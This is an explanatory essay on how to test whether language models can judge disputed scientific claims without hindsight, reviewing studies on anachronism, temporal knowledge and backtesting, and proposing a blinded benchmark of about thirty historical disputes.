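Nobody appears to have published a test of a history model on Semmelweis or Wegener. The nearest attempt is *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a version of GPT-1900 that its developer trained to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation and radioactive decay. It scored 0.58 on the developer's physics test. But all three phenomena did contradict the old physics, so the model could have learned to call the old theory wrong whatever the evidence. Showing it reports of N-rays, which turned out not to exist, would help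 to check for this.

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a very small model trained on Earth-centred astronomy would come up with the idea that the Earth moves, which is harder than judging a claim. The model produced phrases about the Earth's motion but no sustained argument, and extra training on old astronomy made such phrases rarer. It had 110 million parameters and could hardly sustain any explanation for several sentences, so its failure is weak evidence about larger models.

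### Asking a modern model to forget

Telling a modern model to answer as a geologist would have in 1926 would be much easier, but GPT-4o did poorly at this kind of role-play in Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens's *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025). The researchers gave it a passage from a book published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. A program trained to date prose placed the real continuations mostly in the early twentieth century and GPT-4o's mostly in the twenty-first. Showing GPT-4o 20 sample passages instead of one did not help.

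Further training worked better. After Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on about 2,000 old passages, the dating program could barely distinguish the model's prose from the originals. In a separate experiment, experts could still often pick out the real passage. They saw it alongside three answers by different models, including a GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about 200 passages, and chose the real passage 56 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30 percent of the time.

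Most of this evidence concerns style, and a model could write modern prose while still reasoning only from old facts. But in as many as 20 percent of answers, depending on the model, there was a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which shows that the model had not set its later knowledge aside. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may be better at answering as someone from the period would.

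Evidence from medicine suggests that models also have trouble identifying what experts used to believe. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 questions about advice that had changed between versions of a clinical guideline. The models were only 25 to 54 percent as accurate on the older version's advice as on the current version's. This failure is different from hindsight, but a model that can't identify what doctors believed in an earlier year can't reliably judge a claim against those beliefs.

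### Questions frozen before the answers

A backtest gives a system only the literature up to a past date and then compares its output with what happened next. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* applies this to questions about astronomy, with a main cutoff at the end of 2020. A system writes research questions from papers published before the cutoff, and nobody may edit them afterwards. A language model then reads the later papers most similar to each question and decides whether they answered the question and whether the claim behind it held up.

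GPT-4.1 did poorly when it proposed questions from old abstracts alone. Later papers touched on 96 percent of its questions but answered only 15 percent, and none refuted the claim behind a question. Fixed questions about randomly chosen results did almost as well, with 11 percent answered. The results were better when a simple program first found pairs of earlier papers that disagreed about the same planet or star, and GPT-4.1 only turned each disagreement into a question. Later papers answered 39 percent of those questions and refuted the underlying claim in 13 percent.

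Encouragingly, a program can detect conflict between papers without knowing how the conflict ended. Memory alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the share of refuted claims was about 10 percent both for cutoffs inside the model's training period and for one whose later papers appeared after training. But the wording mattered a great deal, since only 2.4 percent led to a refutation when a fixed template turned the same pairs into questions.

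The labels are the weakest part. A non-expert and a professional annotation team independently labelled 90 questions without knowing which system had written them. Agreement between labellers is usually measured by

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two sets of human labels matched on a little over 40 percent of questions, when about 30 percent would have matched by chance, so κ was 0.17. Two recent models from different companies had a κ of 0.60 with each other. Someone who had checked the labels only by comparing those models would have thought the labels far more reliable than they were.

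*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses outcomes that need less interpretation, such as a paper's citation count or whether it wins a prize. A model works without internet access on material from before a cutoff, January 2025 for most models, and predicts the outcomes the researchers would find that November. But the background material includes older papers' citation counts from October 2025, so it can reveal which topics became popular after the cutoff.

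Ye and colleagues also compared how well the models predicted prizes for new papers and for older ones, whose results the models might have seen in training. If memory had helped, scores should have been higher on the older papers, but seven of the 11 models did better on the new ones. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 1.5 percent on old papers and 23.1 percent on new ones. Guessing among the four prize levels would score about 25 percent, so a score near zero suggests that many attempts produced no usable answer. The comparison therefore can't show how much the models remembered.

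Right answers did not always reflect good judgement either. When another model reviewed the agents' working across all the tasks, it found signs of luck or guessing in 43 percent of the successful attempts.

Ten months is also far too short to test most heterodox claims. Specialists took about ten years to accept the bacterial cause of ulcers and far longer to accept continental drift. The astronomy project includes a slower test that avoids leakage entirely, because models wrote its 200 questions before the answers were published. The project froze the questions in August 2026 and will score them no earlier than 2031 against papers published from 2027 to 2030.

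### A test with thirty disputes

None of these experiments measures whether a machine judge can tell right heterodox claims from wrong ones. To test this, researchers could choose a field and period and list the disputed claims from that period's journals before looking up how any of them turned out. Two experts would then independently mark each claim as right, wrong or unresolved, and the test would include only claims that both marked right or both marked wrong. Researchers would match each right claim with a wrong one from the same field and about the same date, as with radium and N-rays. Otherwise a judge could score well just by knowing which fields and decades had produced more successes.

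Someone who doesn't know how the dispute ended should compile a dossier of evidence on each claim, following a fixed search rule, because Fischhoff's experiments found that knowing an outcome changes which facts seem relevant. A second person would disguise the dossier by changing the names, the setting and the scale of the numbers. The researchers would then ask the model which dispute it was reading about and separately score any cases it recognised.

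Each dossier should also have an altered copy in which the decisive finding is reversed. Shechtman found that every diffraction spot came from the whole grain. In the altered copy, different spots would come from different parts of the grain, which would make twinned crystals the better explanation. If a model still favoured quasicrystals, its judgement would probably be based on training data about the case.

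The judge should give a probability that each claim is right, and a separate opinion on whether it deserves more work. Researchers can score the probabilities with the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose two judges are each on the correct side 80 percent of the time. One always gives its preferred answer 80 percent and scores 0.16, while the other always gives it 99 percent and scores 0.196. The second judge pays for its overconfidence.

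Before trusting the results, the researchers should try the test on judges with no skill. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows why. One standard check on a simplified physical model is whether it predicts its own future. A model that reduces everything to zero passed that check on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, because zero is easy to predict. A judge that always sides with the majority, or always prefers the longer dossier, should score about 50 percent on the researchers' test. If it scores much higher, the test is rewarding something other than judgement.

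The number of disputes matters more than the number of answers. Suppose a judge has to score so well that someone guessing would match it no more than 2.5 percent of the time. The table shows how often a judge with a true accuracy of 75 percent would pass:

| Independent disputes | Correct answers needed | Chance that a guesser passes | Chance that a 75% judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Even 5 is not enough | – | – |
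| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 24% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 62% |
| 30 | 21 | 2.1% | 80% |
| 50 | 33 | 1.6% | 94% |

The usual approximation gives nearly the same answer for an 80 percent chance of passing:

*n* ≈ ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.433) / 0.25)² ≈ 29

Here 0.5 and 0.433 are the standard deviations of one answer from a guesser and from the 75 percent judge, and 0.25 is the difference between their accuracies. So the test needs about 30 independent disputes, or 15 matched pairs if the model judges each claim separately. The ten famous claims would be too few even if none of them were in a model's training data.

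Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't solve this. The blinded experiment collected 60 answers per version, but they covered only five episodes. If the 12 answers about each episode correlate at 0.5 (an invented figure), the formula for panels of judges counts them as about two independent answers, so the 60 count as about nine. Comparing two judges takes even more disputes. Reliably distinguishing a judge that is right 75 percent of the time from one that is right 60 percent of the time, to the same standard, would take about 150 disputes per judge if they judged different ones, though probably fewer if they judged the same ones.

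Before anyone used a good score, they would also need to convert it into the probability that an approved claim is right. A judge that classifies 75 percent of right claims and 75 percent of wrong claims correctly has a likelihood ratio of 3. In the invented population of 10 right and 500 wrong claims, its approval would raise the odds that a claim is right from 1 to 50 to 3 to 50, a probability of about 6 percent.

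Researchers could add disputes that are still open, such as the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis. They would record several models' probabilities now, and experts would agree in advance on what evidence would settle each question. These dossiers would not need to be disguised, because nobody knows the outcomes yet, but some answers might take decades.
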